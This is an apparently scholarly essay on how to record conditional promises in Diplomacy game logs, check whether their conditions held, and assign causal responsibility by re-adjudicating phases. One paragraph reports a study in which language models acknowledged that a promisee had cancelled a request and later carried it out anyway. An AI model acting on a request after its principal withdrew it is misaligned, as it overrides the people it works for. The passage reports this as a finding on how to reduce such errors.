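| Consequent | Austria orders its army from Trieste to Albania |
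| Due date | Fall 1902 movement orders |
| "Else" branch | None stated |
| Alternative readings | Russia orders its army out; that particular army gets out; Galicia is empty |

The date of the test includes retreats because a unit that has lost its province does not disappear from the records at once. Before a retreat phase, the DAIDE server still lists a dislodged army along with the provinces it can retreat to. An annotator who checked the list then could find the Russian army under Galicia even though an Austrian army had just driven it out.

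The entry for control mentions Austria because its armies could affect the result, and the researcher will need to know that to find out why if the condition fails. For "if my attack on Munich succeeds", the annotator would name both Austria and the defenders.

An empty "else" branch means only that the promiser said nothing about that case. Austria did not promise to keep its army in Trieste if Russia stayed, so it could still send the army to Albania without breaking its word. In the English example from DAIDE, the annotator would fill the "else" branch with the support for Germany.

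Later messages can change a promise, so the annotator should keep the original message and its date with the record and note any changes. In DAIDE, a later agreement replaces an earlier one that conflicts with it. Albert makes an exception for short agreements, which only suspend longer ones. If Austria and Italy agree to keep Trieste demilitarised and then agree that an Austrian army may pass through in Spring, the demilitarised zone applies again after that.

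The promisee can also release the promiser, and the record shows who can do this. If Italy tells Austria to forget about Albania, Austria is no longer bound by its promise. The same message from France does not release Austria unless Italy has let France decide.

There is some evidence that language models follow promises better with a record of this kind. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, models sometimes acknowledged that the promisee had cancelled a request, then carried it out anyway a few turns later. This error disappeared in four of the five models tested when they kept a list of their own commitments. The accuracy of gpt-6-luna was 49% with only a written policy on who could cancel a promise, and 83% with both the policy and the list. The models tracked their own promises in a scripted office chat, so the result does not show that they could annotate other players' promises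 in Diplomacy.

A condition may also refer to another promise. King and colleagues describe an escrow service that must pass a customer's money to the merchant once the merchant has shipped as promised. In Diplomacy, Italy might tell Germany, "If England gives you Denmark as it promised, I will support you into Burgundy." The annotator can record each promise separately and put England's in the antecedent of Italy's. If England's promise was conditional and has lapsed, England hasn't broken it, but Germany still doesn't have Denmark. The annotator has to decide whether Italy's condition was that England kept its word or that Germany got Denmark.

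Annotators should fill in these fields from the messages before they look at the orders. Otherwise, someone who suspects Austria of betrayal may choose the reading of "leaves" that makes Austria guilty. After reading the orders, the annotator can test the other readings too. If Russia's army moved to Ukraine and nobody else entered Galicia, the choice of reading makes no difference. If the army bounced, the verdict depends on that choice, and the researcher should say so.

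Some conditions are too vague to record this way, such as Italy's "if I'm way ahead on centers" in its offer to England. It is better to mark such a condition as uncheckable unless the players gave a number in another message, because an annotator who picked a threshold, such as a lead of three centres, would be replacing Italy's condition with their own.

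## Reading the answer from the game record

Once an annotator has written down a condition and a date for testing it, the game record should show whether the condition was met. For each phase, a record holds the orders and their results, the positions of the units and the ownership of supply centres. Programs store this information in different ways, so the annotator also has to know which program produced the record.

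Suppose that before the Spring 1902 moves, France tells Italy, "If I take Munich this spring, I will support you into Tyrolia in the fall." France has armies in Burgundy and the Ruhr, Germany has one in Munich, and England has one in Holland. France could give that support from Munich, but not from Burgundy or the Ruhr, because neither borders Tyrolia. So "take" must mean that a French army is in Munich after the Spring moves.

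### Two kinds of record

Duffy and colleagues built their software for language models on an open-source Python engine by Paquette (2019). For each phase, the engine saves the messages, the orders, the results and a "state", which includes every power's units and supply centres. The same record therefore contains France's promise and the Spring orders that determine whether its condition was met. The annotator needs a copy with all the private messages, because the engine shows an ordinary observer only the public ones.

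The engine abbreviates phases and orders. S1902M is the Spring 1902 movement phase, S1902R is the retreat phase after it, F1902M is the Fall movement phase, and W1902A is the winter phase for builds and removals. The order `A BUR - MUN` sends an army from Burgundy to Munich, `A RUH S A BUR - MUN` tells the army in the Ruhr to support that move, and `A MUN H` tells the army in Munich to hold.

A DAIDE server sends similar information in separate messages. After a movement phase, it sends an ORD message for each unit, with the unit's order and result, and then a NOW message with all the positions. If supply centre ownership has just been updated, the server also sends an SCO message listing the owners, between the ORD messages and the NOW message.

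Paquette's engine saves the position *before* the Spring moves under S1902M, so an annotator has to open the next phase's record to see where the units ended up. But a program that requests the history of Spring 1902 from a DAIDE server gets the position *after* the moves. Someone used to DAIDE could open S1902M, see the French army in Burgundy and conclude that the attack had failed, even if it had succeeded.

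### Result codes

DAIDE has six result codes. The labels beside them come from Paquette's *Source code for diplomacy.utils.order_results* (2019), and the engine's main code determines when each one applies.

| DAIDE code | Meaning | Label in Paquette's engine |
|---|---|---|
| SUC | The order succeeded | An empty list, `[]`; for a build, an empty label, `''` |
| BNC | A move or retreat bounced | `bounce` |
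| CUT | An attack cut the support | `cut` |
| DSR | An army's convoy failed because an attack dislodged a fleet carrying it | `no convoy` for the army |
| NSO | The order needed a matching order that nobody gave | `void` for a support or convoy; `no convoy` for an army without a convoy |
| RET | An attack dislodged the unit, which must retreat | `dislodged` |

The engine has three more labels. It puts `disrupted` on a convoying fleet when an attack breaks the convoy, and replaces this with `dislodged` if the fleet loses its province. It uses `disband` for a dislodged unit that leaves the board, and `maybe` only while resolving convoys. A unit can have more than one label, so an army that attacks, bounces and then loses its own province has the result `['bounce', 'dislodged']`.

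An empty result list is easy to misread because an army can have one whether it moved successfully, held its ground, or received no order and held by default. The engine's result lookup function even returns an empty list for a unit that didn't exist. The annotator should therefore find the order first and then read its result.

When a game ends in a draw, the engine clears the current orders and saves an empty set of results for the last phase. A condition about those orders has no answer, and the annotator should not count the missing results as successes.

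Another problem is that a bounced attack and a cut support look the same in logs of DAIDE programs playing on Paquette's engine. Paquette's *Source code for diplomacy.daide.notifications* (2019) lists all six result codes, but the engine sends only SUC for a success and NSO for any failure. The annotator can still see from the positions whether an army moved, but has to work out from the orders whether anyone cut a support.

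Programmers use Lucas Kruijswijk's Diplomacy Adjudicator Test Cases to check how their engines resolve orders. According to the description of a Diplomacy program on Hackage, a library of Haskell software, the tests are very helpful for finding ambiguities in the rulebook. Paquette's code ignores the coast that a player names in a support order, and cites one of the tests at that point. The tests cover what happens on the board, so two programs can pass the same test and still label the result differently in their logs.

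### France's attack on Munich

In Spring 1902, France attacks Munich from Burgundy with support from the Ruhr. The German army in Munich holds, and the English army moves from Holland to the Ruhr.

| Order in Paquette's engine | Result | DAIDE message |
|---|---|---|
| `A BUR - MUN` | `['bounce']` | `ORD (SPR 1902) ((FRA AMY BUR) MTO MUN) (BNC)` |
| `A RUH S A BUR - MUN` | `['cut']` | `ORD (SPR 1902) ((FRA AMY RUH) SUP (FRA AMY BUR) MTO MUN) (CUT)` |
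| `A MUN H` | `[]` | `ORD (SPR 1902) ((GER AMY MUN) HLD) (SUC)` |
| `A HOL - RUH` | `['bounce']` | `ORD (SPR 1902) ((ENG AMY HOL) MTO RUH) (BNC)` |

The engine first matches supports to moves. France's support is valid, so the attack on Munich starts with a strength of 2. The engine then checks for attacks on supporting units, and England's attack on the Ruhr cuts the support. Both attacks are then 1 against 1, so France's army bounces in Munich and England's bounces in the Ruhr.

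To find out whether France took Munich, the annotator opens F1902M. It lists `A BUR` and `A RUH` among France's units and `A MUN` among Germany's. The condition is false, so the promise has lapsed and France owes Italy no support in the fall.

The positions are enough to answer the question in this case. The labels and orders help explain the answer. The label `cut` shows that the attack failed after France had lost its support, and the orders show that the English army was the only unit attacking the Ruhr.

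### Where to look for each kind of condition

The fields to read depend on what the condition is about. In Paquette's engine, an annotator can find them as follows.

| Condition | Example | What to read | Phase record |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order | "If Russia orders its army out of Galicia" | Russia's orders, whatever their results | S1902M |
| The result of an order | "If nobody cuts my support" | The order, then its result | S1902M |
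| A position after Spring | "If no Russian unit is in Galicia" | Units | F1902M |
| A position after Fall | "If France is out of Belgium by winter" | Units | W1902A, or S1903M if there was no build phase |
| Ownership of a centre | "If Russia loses Sevastopol this year" | Supply centres | W1902A, or S1903M if there was no build phase |
| A build | "If Russia builds a fleet" | Orders, then results | W1902A |

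Retreats can change whether a condition about positions is met. Suppose Russia's army moves from Galicia to Ukraine, while a Turkish attack drives another Russian army out of Rumania. Galicia is empty after the moves, but if nobody else tried to enter it, the army from Rumania can retreat there. If it does, an annotator will find a Russian army in Galicia in F1902M but not in S1902R. For a promise due in the fall, F1902M is usually the better choice because it records the position the promiser saw when writing the Fall orders.

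If the condition is about the moment before retreats, the annotator can use S1902R, where an asterisk marks each dislodged unit. `*A GAL` is an army that is about to leave Galicia and should not count as being there. When a dislodged unit has nowhere to go, the engine removes it immediately. There may then be no S1902R, and the unit is missing from F1902M.

To check the board after a Fall turn, the annotator has to use the position before the winter builds. For Fall 1902, that is W1902A. S1903M includes any units that players built that winter, so a fleet in Sevastopol could be new or could have been there since the fall. If no power had to build or remove anything, the engine skips W1902A, and S1903M shows the position at the end of the fall.

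The saved orders alone aren't enough to check a condition about a build. The engine leaves invalid build orders out of them, although it records those orders as `void` in the results. It also leaves out orders to waive a build. A player who tried and failed to build a fleet can therefore look the same in the saved orders as one who never tried.

The four events in Galicia from the earlier promise by Austria show why an annotator may have to read several fields.

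| What happens | Russia's orders | Results | Russian units in F1902M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful move to Ukraine | `A GAL - UKR` | `[]` | `A UKR` |
| Bounced move to Rumania | `A GAL - RUM` | `['bounce']` | `A GAL` |
| Dislodgement by Austria | `A GAL H` | `['dislodged']` | `A UKR` |
| Replacement from Warsaw | `A GAL - UKR`, `A WAR - GAL` | `[]` for both | `A UKR`, `A GAL` |

The units in F1902M are the same in the first and third cases, and only the orders and results distinguish them. In the fourth, only the orders show that the army in Galicia is a new one.

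### A centre taken in Spring

If France's attack on Munich had succeeded, `A MUN` would have been among France's units in F1902M, but `MUN` would still have been among Germany's supply centres, because the engine transfers an occupied centre only when it reaches the winter phase.

If a promise made in 1902 has the condition "if France takes Munich this year", the annotator can stop at F1902M if "takes" means occupies, but needs the list of centres in W1902A or S1903M if it means owns.

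The saved state also has a field called `influence`, which looks like a list of each power's territory. When a power's unit enters a province, the engine immediately adds the province to that power's list and removes it from every other list. If a French army entered Munich in Spring, Munich would move to France's list months before France could own the centre, and it would stay there after the army left until another power's unit entered. An annotator should not use `influence` to determine who owns a centre or where units are now.

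DAIDE's SCO message is a safer source for who owns each centre, but its date can be misleading. A server normally sends SCO at the start of the game and after each Fall turn. But when a program asks for the history of any turn, the server includes SCO whether or not ownership has changed, so an SCO message for Spring 1902 doesn't mean a centre changed owner that spring.

### Attacks that do not cut support

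An annotator who has only the orders, or a log that marks every failure as NSO, must work out which attacks cut a support. Any attack on the supporting unit usually does, but Paquette's code has three exceptions.

A power cannot cut its own support. If the army in Holland had been French, its move to the Ruhr would have bounced without cutting the French support for the attack on Munich.

The second exception applies when the attack comes from the province at which the support is aimed. France's army in the Ruhr is supporting an attack on Munich, so a German attack from Munich does not cut that support unless it dislodges the French army. Here is what happens if the German army attacks the Ruhr instead of holding, compared with England's attack:

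| Attack on the Ruhr | France's support | Does France enter Munich? |
|---|---|---|
| England attacks from Holland while Germany holds Munich | Cut | No; it is 1 against 1 |
| Germany attacks from Munich without support | Not cut | Yes; it is 2 against 1 |
| Germany attacks from Munich with support from an army in Kiel | Cut, because the attack dislodges the French army in the Ruhr | Yes; the German army has left Munich empty |
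| The same attack, while another German army moves from Berlin to Munich | Cut for the same reason | No; it is 1 against 1 |

In the second row, Germany's attack on the Ruhr bounces, so its army stays in Munich and the French attack dislodges it. In the third row, France's support is labeled `cut`, but its army is in Munich and its promise to Italy is due, so relying on one label can give the wrong answer.

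Kruijswijk's *The Math of Adjudication*, an article on the Diplomacy website The Diplomatic Pouch, separates these supports from others. The rule that a dislodged unit's support is cut matters only for these supports, because an attack that doesn't dislodge the unit leaves them intact.

The third exception concerns convoys. An army that arrives by sea cannot cut support for a fleet carrying it, or for an attack on that fleet. Without this exception, the army could protect its convoy by attacking the unit that supports the attack on the fleet. In Paquette's code, the exception does not apply if the army has another convoy route that avoids the fleet.

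Programs can resolve unusual convoys differently. The Diplomatic Pouch's *Rule Exceptions and Interpretations* describes a position in which England attacks a French fleet in the Mid-Atlantic that is convoying an army to Brest. A French fleet in Spain supports the convoying fleet, and Italy convoys an army from Tuscany to attack Spain, with support from Marseilles. Under a literal reading of an older rule, Italy dislodges the fleet in Spain but does not cut its support, because the support is for a convoying fleet. Paquette's code would treat the support as cut, since the Italian army does not travel through the Mid-Atlantic.

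Few promises will depend on a position like this. If one does, the annotator should use the result from the program that ran the game, because the players had to continue the game from that result, even if another program would have produced a different one.

### Supports that match no move

In the recorded game, England offered to give up Denmark in return for Italy's support into Brest. Suppose Italy orders the support, but England sends its unit somewhere else. Paquette's engine labels Italy's order `void`, and DAIDE labels it NSO. If the condition was that Italy *ordered* the support, Italy has met it, and England must still give up Denmark to keep its promise, despite the label.

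E-mail games contain many orders like this. According to The Diplomatic Pouch's *No Press Diplomacy*, the judges that run these games check whether a supporting unit could itself move to the province where it gives support, but accept some orders that the official rules would not allow. Every accepted order appears in the results. In games without messages, players can therefore use an order that does nothing on the board to signal what they want, so a support in such a record may be a suggestion for next turn.

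Paquette's engine also labels a support `void` when it would help to dislodge one of the supporting power's own units, which the rules don't allow. Suppose England leaves the Ruhr alone and the French army there holds instead of supporting. A German army in Kiel supports the French attack on Munich, where Germany has another army. Germany's order matches France's move, but the support is `void` and the French army bounces. If France had promised something "if Germany supports me into Munich", the annotator would find the order and then have to decide whether France had wanted only the show of support or Munich itself.

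### Orders that are missing from the record

Sometimes the order in the record isn't the one the player tried to give. In the software by Duffy and colleagues, a language model that writes an invalid order gets another chance. If it still fails, the software substitutes a hold. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of orders in their main tests, so this could affect many promises.

Suppose France has taken Munich, so its promise to support Italy into Tyrolia is now due. Italy's army is in Piedmont, but the model playing France mistakenly places it in Venice and writes `A MUN S A VEN - TYR`. The engine rejects the order because there is no army in Venice. If the model repeats the mistake, its army holds. The saved orders then look the same as those of a player who decided not to help, although this model tried to keep its promise and named the wrong province.

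The same thing can happen to a condition. If Russia's model orders its army in Galicia to move to a province that Galicia doesn't border, the record will contain a hold instead. The condition "if Russia leaves Galicia" is false because the army stayed. But "if Russia tries to leave" depends on whether an impossible order counts as an attempt, and someone who has only the record can't consider that question because they don't know the model wrote such an order.

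An annotator also can't spot these holds by their rarity, because holds can be common. Before the researchers changed its prompt, 58.9% of the orders from one of their models, Mistral-Small, were holds.

Paquette's engine does not normally save an order that it rejects. It adds a message to a list of errors, then clears the list before resolving the phase. A unit with no other order holds by default and may be missing from the saved orders. With the `NO_CHECK` option, the engine keeps the player's original text and marks an invalid order as `void` when it resolves the phase.

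DAIDE servers normally reply to an invalid order with a short code for the error, such as FAR if the provinces aren't adjacent or NSU if there is no such unit. The program that sent the order receives this reply and should then submit a corrected order. The later ORD message contains the order that the server processed. DAIDE also has an option to accept any properly written order for the player's own unit, and the reason for rejection can then appear as the order's result.

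These codes are less useful on Paquette's engine. *Source code for diplomacy.daide.responses* (2019) gives every rejected order the code NYU ("not your unit"), whatever the mistake was. Someone reading the replies could think France had tried to order a German army when it had only given the wrong location for an Italian one.

The best remedy is to save each model's raw replies, including failed attempts, along with the orders the engine finally used. The annotator can then mark which orders were replaced. For older games without the raw replies, the annotator can say that a unit held, but not that its player chose to hold.

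### Motives and responsibility

Even a complete set of orders does not show why a player gave them. England could have moved from Holland to the Ruhr to try to occupy it, to do Germany a favour, or because France had asked for the attack so that it would have an excuse not to help Italy. The orders and results would be the same in each case. Evidence of the motive would have to come from the players' messages or, for language models, from what they wrote about their plans.

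The results also don't show who was responsible for the bounce, because `bounce` in Paquette's engine doesn't name an opponent. Some other programs give more detail. In jDip, a Java program, a bounced result can include the opposing unit and the strengths of the attack and defence (*Package dip.order.result*). A Haskell program has a similar result that names the unit or units that stopped a move (Vieth 2015, *Diplomacy.OrderResolution*).

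For France's attack, such a result would list only the German army in Munich, because it was in the way. The English army would be left out because it was never in Munich, even though France's attack would have succeeded if that army had stayed in Holland.

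## Finding out who made the condition fail

France promised to support Italy into Tyrolia if France took Munich. England's army then attacked the Ruhr and cut the support from the French army there, so France's attack on Munich bounced. The attack would also have bounced if France had ordered its army in the Ruhr to hold. Either way, the next phase would begin with the same armies in the same provinces, and the French attack would be labelled `bounce`. Someone who reads only that result cannot tell whether England stopped France or France never made a serious attempt.

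### Resolving the phase again

The record contains everyone's orders, so a researcher can change some of them and work out what would have happened. Re-adjudication means resolving a phase again with one or more orders changed. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Load the position and orders for the phase that decided the condition, and check that the adjudicator reproduces the recorded results.
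2. Choose a power and pick out the orders that could have affected the condition.
3. Replace those orders with holds and leave all the others alone.
4. Resolve the phase and test the condition again.
5. Restore the original orders and repeat the test for the next power.

If the condition comes true in step 4, that power's orders caused the original failure. In the Munich example, England's army now holds in Holland, so the French support counts. France attacks Munich with a strength of 2 against 1 and enters, which means England's move caused the failure.

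The best program for this is the adjudicator that ran the game. You can check its result with *godip*, an open-source adjudicator with a free web service, which its developers have tested against over 5,000 real games.

Step 2 needs care, because a unit that holds can still block a province. In the rulebook's sample game, Austria's armies from Trieste and Vienna stopped a Russian army from moving from Galicia to Budapest. If those two armies hold instead, the Russian army gets through, because Austria had also ordered its army in Budapest to move to Serbia. A researcher who replaced *all* of Austria's orders with holds would leave that army in Budapest, where it would block the Russians, and would wrongly conclude that Austria's orders had made no difference.

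Replacing orders with holds also can't show whether a unit that was already holding made the condition fail. France would have entered Munich if the German army had left for Tyrolia, but it seems odd to blame Germany for staying in its own supply centre. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern argues that a theory of causation needs some account of what normally happens. Holding is a reasonable default in Diplomacy because a unit without an order holds.

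### When either of two orders is enough

Now add a Russian army in Berlin that supports the German army in Munich. All the other orders stay the same.

| Whose orders become holds? | French attack | Defence of Munich | Does France enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1 | 2 | No |
| England's | 2 | 2 | No |
| Russia's | 1 | 1 | No |
| England's and Russia's | 2 | 1 | Yes |

The procedure so far is a version of what lawyers call the but-for test, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Here, the attack still fails if we take away only England's move or only Russia's support, so neither act passes the test, even though France would have taken Munich if both powers had held.

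Let E be 1 if England attacks the Ruhr and 0 otherwise, and let R be 1 if Russia supports Munich and 0 otherwise. France's strength is 2 − E and the defence is 1 + R. The attack fails when 2 − E ≤ 1 + R, which is the same as E + R ≥ 1, so either order alone is enough to make the attack fail.

Halpern discusses a forest fire with the same structure in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014). Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Again, neither is a cause under the but-for test.

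Legal scholars developed another test for such cases. An event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result but would not have been enough without that event. Richard Wright named this the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set", in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). Wright and Puppe's *Causation* (2016) traces the idea to the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré.

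England's move is a cause of the attack's failure. With the French orders, the German hold and England's move, but without Russia's support, the attack fails, 1 against 1. If England's move is also removed, the attack succeeds, 2 against 1. Russia's support is a cause too, because with the same French and German orders it stops the attack, 2 against 2, even if England stays in Holland.

Halpern points out that the NESS test does not define "sufficient". If it meant "enough no matter what anyone else does", England's move would not qualify, because Russia could have supported the French attack from Berlin and made it 2 against 1. A practical solution is to assume that the units outside the set hold.

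Halpern and Judea Pearl use equations like the one above. Their original definition lets a researcher test England's move in an imagined case where Russia gives no support. England's move decides the result in that case, and Russia's support decides it in a case where England doesn't make its move, so both are causes. The definition has further conditions to keep this method from counting too many things as causes.

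Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a stricter test, in which a researcher testing England's move may hold other facts as they were but may not change them. Russia's support therefore has to stay, and England's move makes no difference. The cause is the pair of orders, and each order is only part of a cause. An advantage of this definition is that it distinguishes cases where either order was enough from cases where both were needed. An annotator can record the same information by writing "England and Russia, either enough".

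England's move and Russia's support take effect together, so the order in which people resolve them is no reason to give England all the credit. People usually resolve cut supports first, but only because that order is convenient for the calculation. Kruijswijk's article on The Diplomatic Pouch describes it as a simple rule of thumb for resolving orders by hand.

### Larger groups

If replacing any single power's orders makes no difference, the obvious next step is to replace the orders of several powers at once. This can implicate powers that had nothing to do with the result. Suppose Turkey moves an army from Constantinople to Bulgaria in the same phase. Replacing the English, Russian and Turkish orders together lets France into Munich, even though Turkey's order had no effect there.

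Wright and Puppe make this objection to a rule in German criminal law, the "formula of alternatives". Under that rule, each of several conditions is a cause if removing any one of them leaves the result unchanged but removing all of them prevents it. The remedy in Diplomacy is to look for the smallest groups of players whose moves, removed together, would have prevented the result. England and Russia form one, because France still fails if either of them acts alone. Turkey is not part of that group, because adding it changes nothing.

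Sometimes no single order is enough to stop the attack. For example, France could have another army in Kiel that also supports the attack on Munich, and Austria could have an army in Silesia that supports the defence. England still cuts the support from the Ruhr and Russia still supports Munich, so the attack has a strength of 2 against 3. France would succeed if any two of England, Russia and Austria had ordered their units to hold, but not if only one had.

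This resembles a case in Wright and Puppe where three people vote for a proposal that needs two votes. No single vote is necessary or sufficient, but any two are enough. The NESS test counts each vote as a cause because it is a necessary part of a sufficient pair, and it counts the orders of England, Russia and Austria as causes for the same reason.

A researcher who wants a number can use Halpern's "degree of responsibility", which is 1/(k + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the order in question. England has a degree of 1 in the original Munich example and 1/2 once Russia supports Munich as well. In the example with three defending powers, each has a degree of 1/2. These add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of the blame. Halpern admits the formula is naive, and I would not trust it more than a list of the powers involved.

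The degree also depends on whether one counts orders or powers. Either of Austria's armies, from Trieste or Vienna, was enough to keep the Russian army out of Budapest, so each order has a degree of 1/2. Together, the two orders have a degree of 1. Since powers make promises, it usually makes sense to group each power's relevant orders.

### Did France try?

To test whether the promiser made the condition fail by leaving a unit idle, the researcher has to replace the unit's hold with what the promiser should have ordered, since another hold would change nothing. The two main candidates are the orders the promiser said it would give and the best orders available to it.

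Suppose France told Italy that it would attack Munich from Burgundy with support from the Ruhr. This time Russia has no army in Berlin. France orders the attack but leaves its army in the Ruhr idle, and England stays in Holland. The attack fails, 1 against 1. With the support France had described, it would have succeeded, 2 against 1, so France's own orders made the condition fail.

If England also attacks the Ruhr, it is less obvious who made the condition fail. France would get into Munich only if the promised support were ordered and England held. If only the support order changed, England's attack would cut the support, and if only England's order changed, France would still have no support.

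The table for this case would look like the one with England and Russia, but here England's attack didn't stop anything. Wright and Puppe distinguish two fires that merge and burn down a house from a fire that reaches the house after another has destroyed it. England's attack is like the late fire because France had never ordered the support that England attacked.

Halpern's modified definition gives the same answer if the researcher records whether England cut a support. England did not, and if that fact is held fixed, France's promised support would have taken Munich, so France's idle army is the cause and England's move is not. Without that detail, the two would again look like joint causes. The verdict can therefore depend on what the researcher includes in the model.

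Even if France had tried, Italy would have gained nothing, because England would have cut the support. Wright and Puppe treat the fact that a harm would have happened anyway as a possible limit on legal responsibility, separate from the question of what caused it. An annotator can likewise record both that France's idle army caused the failure and that the orders France promised would have failed too.

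The same reasoning applies if France leaves its army in Burgundy and never orders the attack, since England and Germany then have no attack to defeat. Whether the attack would have succeeded is worth recording, but France's failure to order it is still why France doesn't take Munich.

### The best orders available

The two baselines can give different results even when France keeps its word about the attack. In the original example, France attacked from Burgundy with support from the Ruhr, as it had said it would, so it did nothing wrong when measured against its stated plan.

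But France could have taken Munich by attacking from the Ruhr with support from the army in Burgundy. England's move to the Ruhr would not have cut that support, and France would have won, 2 against 1. On this baseline, France's choice of orders and England's move both made the difference. If Russia had also supported Munich, no orders for the two French armies could have succeeded, because their maximum strength of 2 would only have equalled the defender's.

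Better orders are easy to find after seeing England's. France could not see those, although it could tell from the map that an army in Holland can reach the Ruhr but not Burgundy. Even if attacking from the Ruhr was the best way to take Munich, France might have had a good reason to prefer its original plan, because the attack would have left the Ruhr open to England.

Choosing a baseline is a familiar problem in law. Wright and Puppe consider a driver who caused an accident while going ten miles an hour over the speed limit. They ask how fast he would otherwise have gone, or whether he would have been playing golf instead. The usual legal solution is to change as little as possible about what happened.

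For Diplomacy, the orders the promiser announced seem the best starting point, because they come from the messages and require no hindsight. The best orders the promiser could have given are a useful second test, particularly when the promiser announced no plan or one that could not work. An annotator should then consider what the promiser could have known, and should not treat a clumsy attack as proof of bad faith.

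Whichever baseline the annotator uses, re-adjudication will show England's move as a cause even if France secretly asked for it, so the annotator still needs to check the messages.

### The promisee's part

Italy can also make the condition fail, even though it stands to gain French support. Suppose an Italian army in Bohemia supports the German army in Munich, while England stays in Holland and Russia has no army in Berlin. France attacks Munich with its promised support and bounces, 2 against 2. If Italy's army had held instead, France would have entered Munich, so Italy made the condition of its own promise fail.

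If England also attacks the Ruhr, Italy's order and England's are each enough to stop France. Italy's degree of responsibility then falls from 1 to 1/2, even though its order hasn't changed.

Halpern also describes a "degree of blame", which averages responsibility over the situations a person thought possible. If Italy thought there was an even chance that England would attack, its degree of blame would be (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4. The calculation needs a precise estimate of what Italy believed, and most game records don't contain enough evidence for one.

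If Italy's army in Bohemia had supported France's attack, the attack would have succeeded, 2 against 1, even with England cutting the support from the Ruhr. But an army that merely held should not count as having stopped France unless Italy had said it would help. Otherwise, every power with an idle unit near Munich would be a cause of the failure.

### Where re-adjudication stops working

Changing one power's orders while keeping everyone else's is reasonable within a single phase, because players cannot react to orders they have not seen. However, England might have revealed its plan in a message, and other players could have reacted to that.

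This stops being true in the next phase. If England had held in Spring, France would have taken Munich, and everyone would have written different orders for the Fall. Germany would probably have tried to retake Munich. The recorded Fall orders might even include one for a French army in Burgundy that would no longer have been there. Re-adjudication can therefore show that England kept France out of Munich in Spring, but not that France would have met the condition "if I own Munich by winter".

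Retreats can cause the same problem sooner. An army that loses its province only in the re-adjudicated phase has no recorded retreat order. If the condition is that no Russian unit is in Galicia, and a Russian army could retreat there, the researcher can report only that the result depends on the retreat.

The number of possible changes also limits what can be tested. Seven powers form only 127 groups, which a computer can test quickly. But the board can hold as many as 34 units, and replacing every combination of their orders with holds would take more than 17 billion tests. Searching for the promiser's best orders takes even longer because each unit has several choices. Ignoring supports and convoys, the armies in Burgundy and the Ruhr alone have 48 combinations of holds and moves.

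Most of those tests are unnecessary. Kruijswijk's article in The Diplomatic Pouch explains that an adjudicator resolves an order by first resolving the orders its result depends on. A researcher can trace those dependencies back from the failed attack and test the orders they lead to first. The researcher still has to search separately for orders that players could have given but didn't.

A few positions have no single outcome under the basic rules for strength and support. The Diplomatic Pouch gives an example in which English fleets in the North Sea and Skagerrak convoy an army from Edinburgh to Sweden. A German fleet in Denmark attacks the Skagerrak with support from a fleet in Sweden. Russia attacks the North Sea from the Norwegian Sea, with support from Norway.

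Suppose England promised something on the condition that its fleet was still in the Skagerrak after these moves. Russia dislodges the fleet in the North Sea, which breaks the convoy, so the English army doesn't reach Sweden to cut the German support. Germany therefore dislodges the fleet in the Skagerrak with a strength of 2 against 1, and the condition fails.

We can test whether Russia was responsible by replacing its orders with holds. The orders then have two consistent results. If the convoy works, the English army cuts the support in Sweden, the German attack bounces and the fleet stays in the Skagerrak. If the German attack succeeds, it breaks the convoy, so the army can't cut the support. Russia made the difference only in the first case.

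The actual phase had only one result, and the re-adjudication created the paradox. Halpern's methods do not solve it either, because he restricts them to models without such loops, so adjudicators need an extra rule. *Think you're a good Diplomacy adjudicator?*, a post about a convoy paradox in a real game, applies the convoy exception to the rule on cutting support. Under that exception, the English army cannot cut the German support, so the German attack succeeds even without Russia's help. Russia's orders therefore did not make the condition fail.

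jDip's *DATC Compliance Statement* names the Szykman rule as its method for convoy paradoxes and says that the Diplomacy Adjudicator Test Cases prefer it. The test cases themselves change too: *After 15 years, version 3.0 of the DATC!* announces a revision prompted by the 2023 rulebook. When a finding about who caused a failure depends on one of these rules, the annotator should record the rule and the version of the program along with the finding.

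## Whether a failed condition excuses the promiser

Austria promised Italy that it would move its army from Trieste to Albania in Fall 1902 if no Russian unit was in Galicia after the Spring moves. Suppose the Russian army stays in Galicia and Austria's army stays in Trieste. Hardly anyone would accuse Austria of breaking its promise, but a researcher still has to record either that Austria kept the promise or that the promise lapsed because its condition wasn't met.

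Whether a failed condition excuses the promiser depends partly on what "if" means, which philosophers have long argued about. Dorothy Edgington reviews their theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* and tests them on commands and promises as well as statements.

### Trivial fulfilment

The argument for "kept" comes from elementary logic. In the truth table that students learn for "if A, then B", the sentence is false only when A is true and B is false. An "if" with this table is a material conditional, and it means the same as "not A, or B". Applied to promises, it gives Austria credit whenever the Russians stay:

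| Is Galicia free of Russian units? | Does Austria move to Albania? | Trivial fulfilment | Lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| Yes | No | Broken | Broken |
| No | Yes | Kept | Lapsed |
| No | No | Kept | Lapsed |

An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a good argument for the material conditional. Suppose a bag holds two balls and you know only that at least one is red. That is enough to conclude that if the first ball isn't red, the second one is. Similarly, Italy mainly wants to avoid one outcome, in which the Russians have gone and the Austrian army is still in Trieste. If Austria prevents this, it may seem to have done all it promised.

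Edgington's best-known objection concerns a doctor who tells a nurse to change a patient's dressing if the patient is alive in the morning. The nurse smothers the patient. If the order meant "see to it that the patient is dead or has a new dressing", the nurse has carried it out. That is absurd, and so is counting the nurse among the staff who followed the doctor's instructions that night.

Silva (2023), in *Making Conditional Speech Acts in the Material Way*, defends the truth table against this example. Silva argues that the nurse violated a tacit assumption that nurses keep their patients alive, but did not disobey the order, because only a nurse with a living patient could disobey it. Silva also says that only changing the dressing would count as *executing* the order. On this view, the nurse neither executed nor disobeyed the order, even though the conditional is true, which weakens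 the case for trivial fulfilment. A researcher who follows Silva can call the "if" sentence true without recording the promise as kept.

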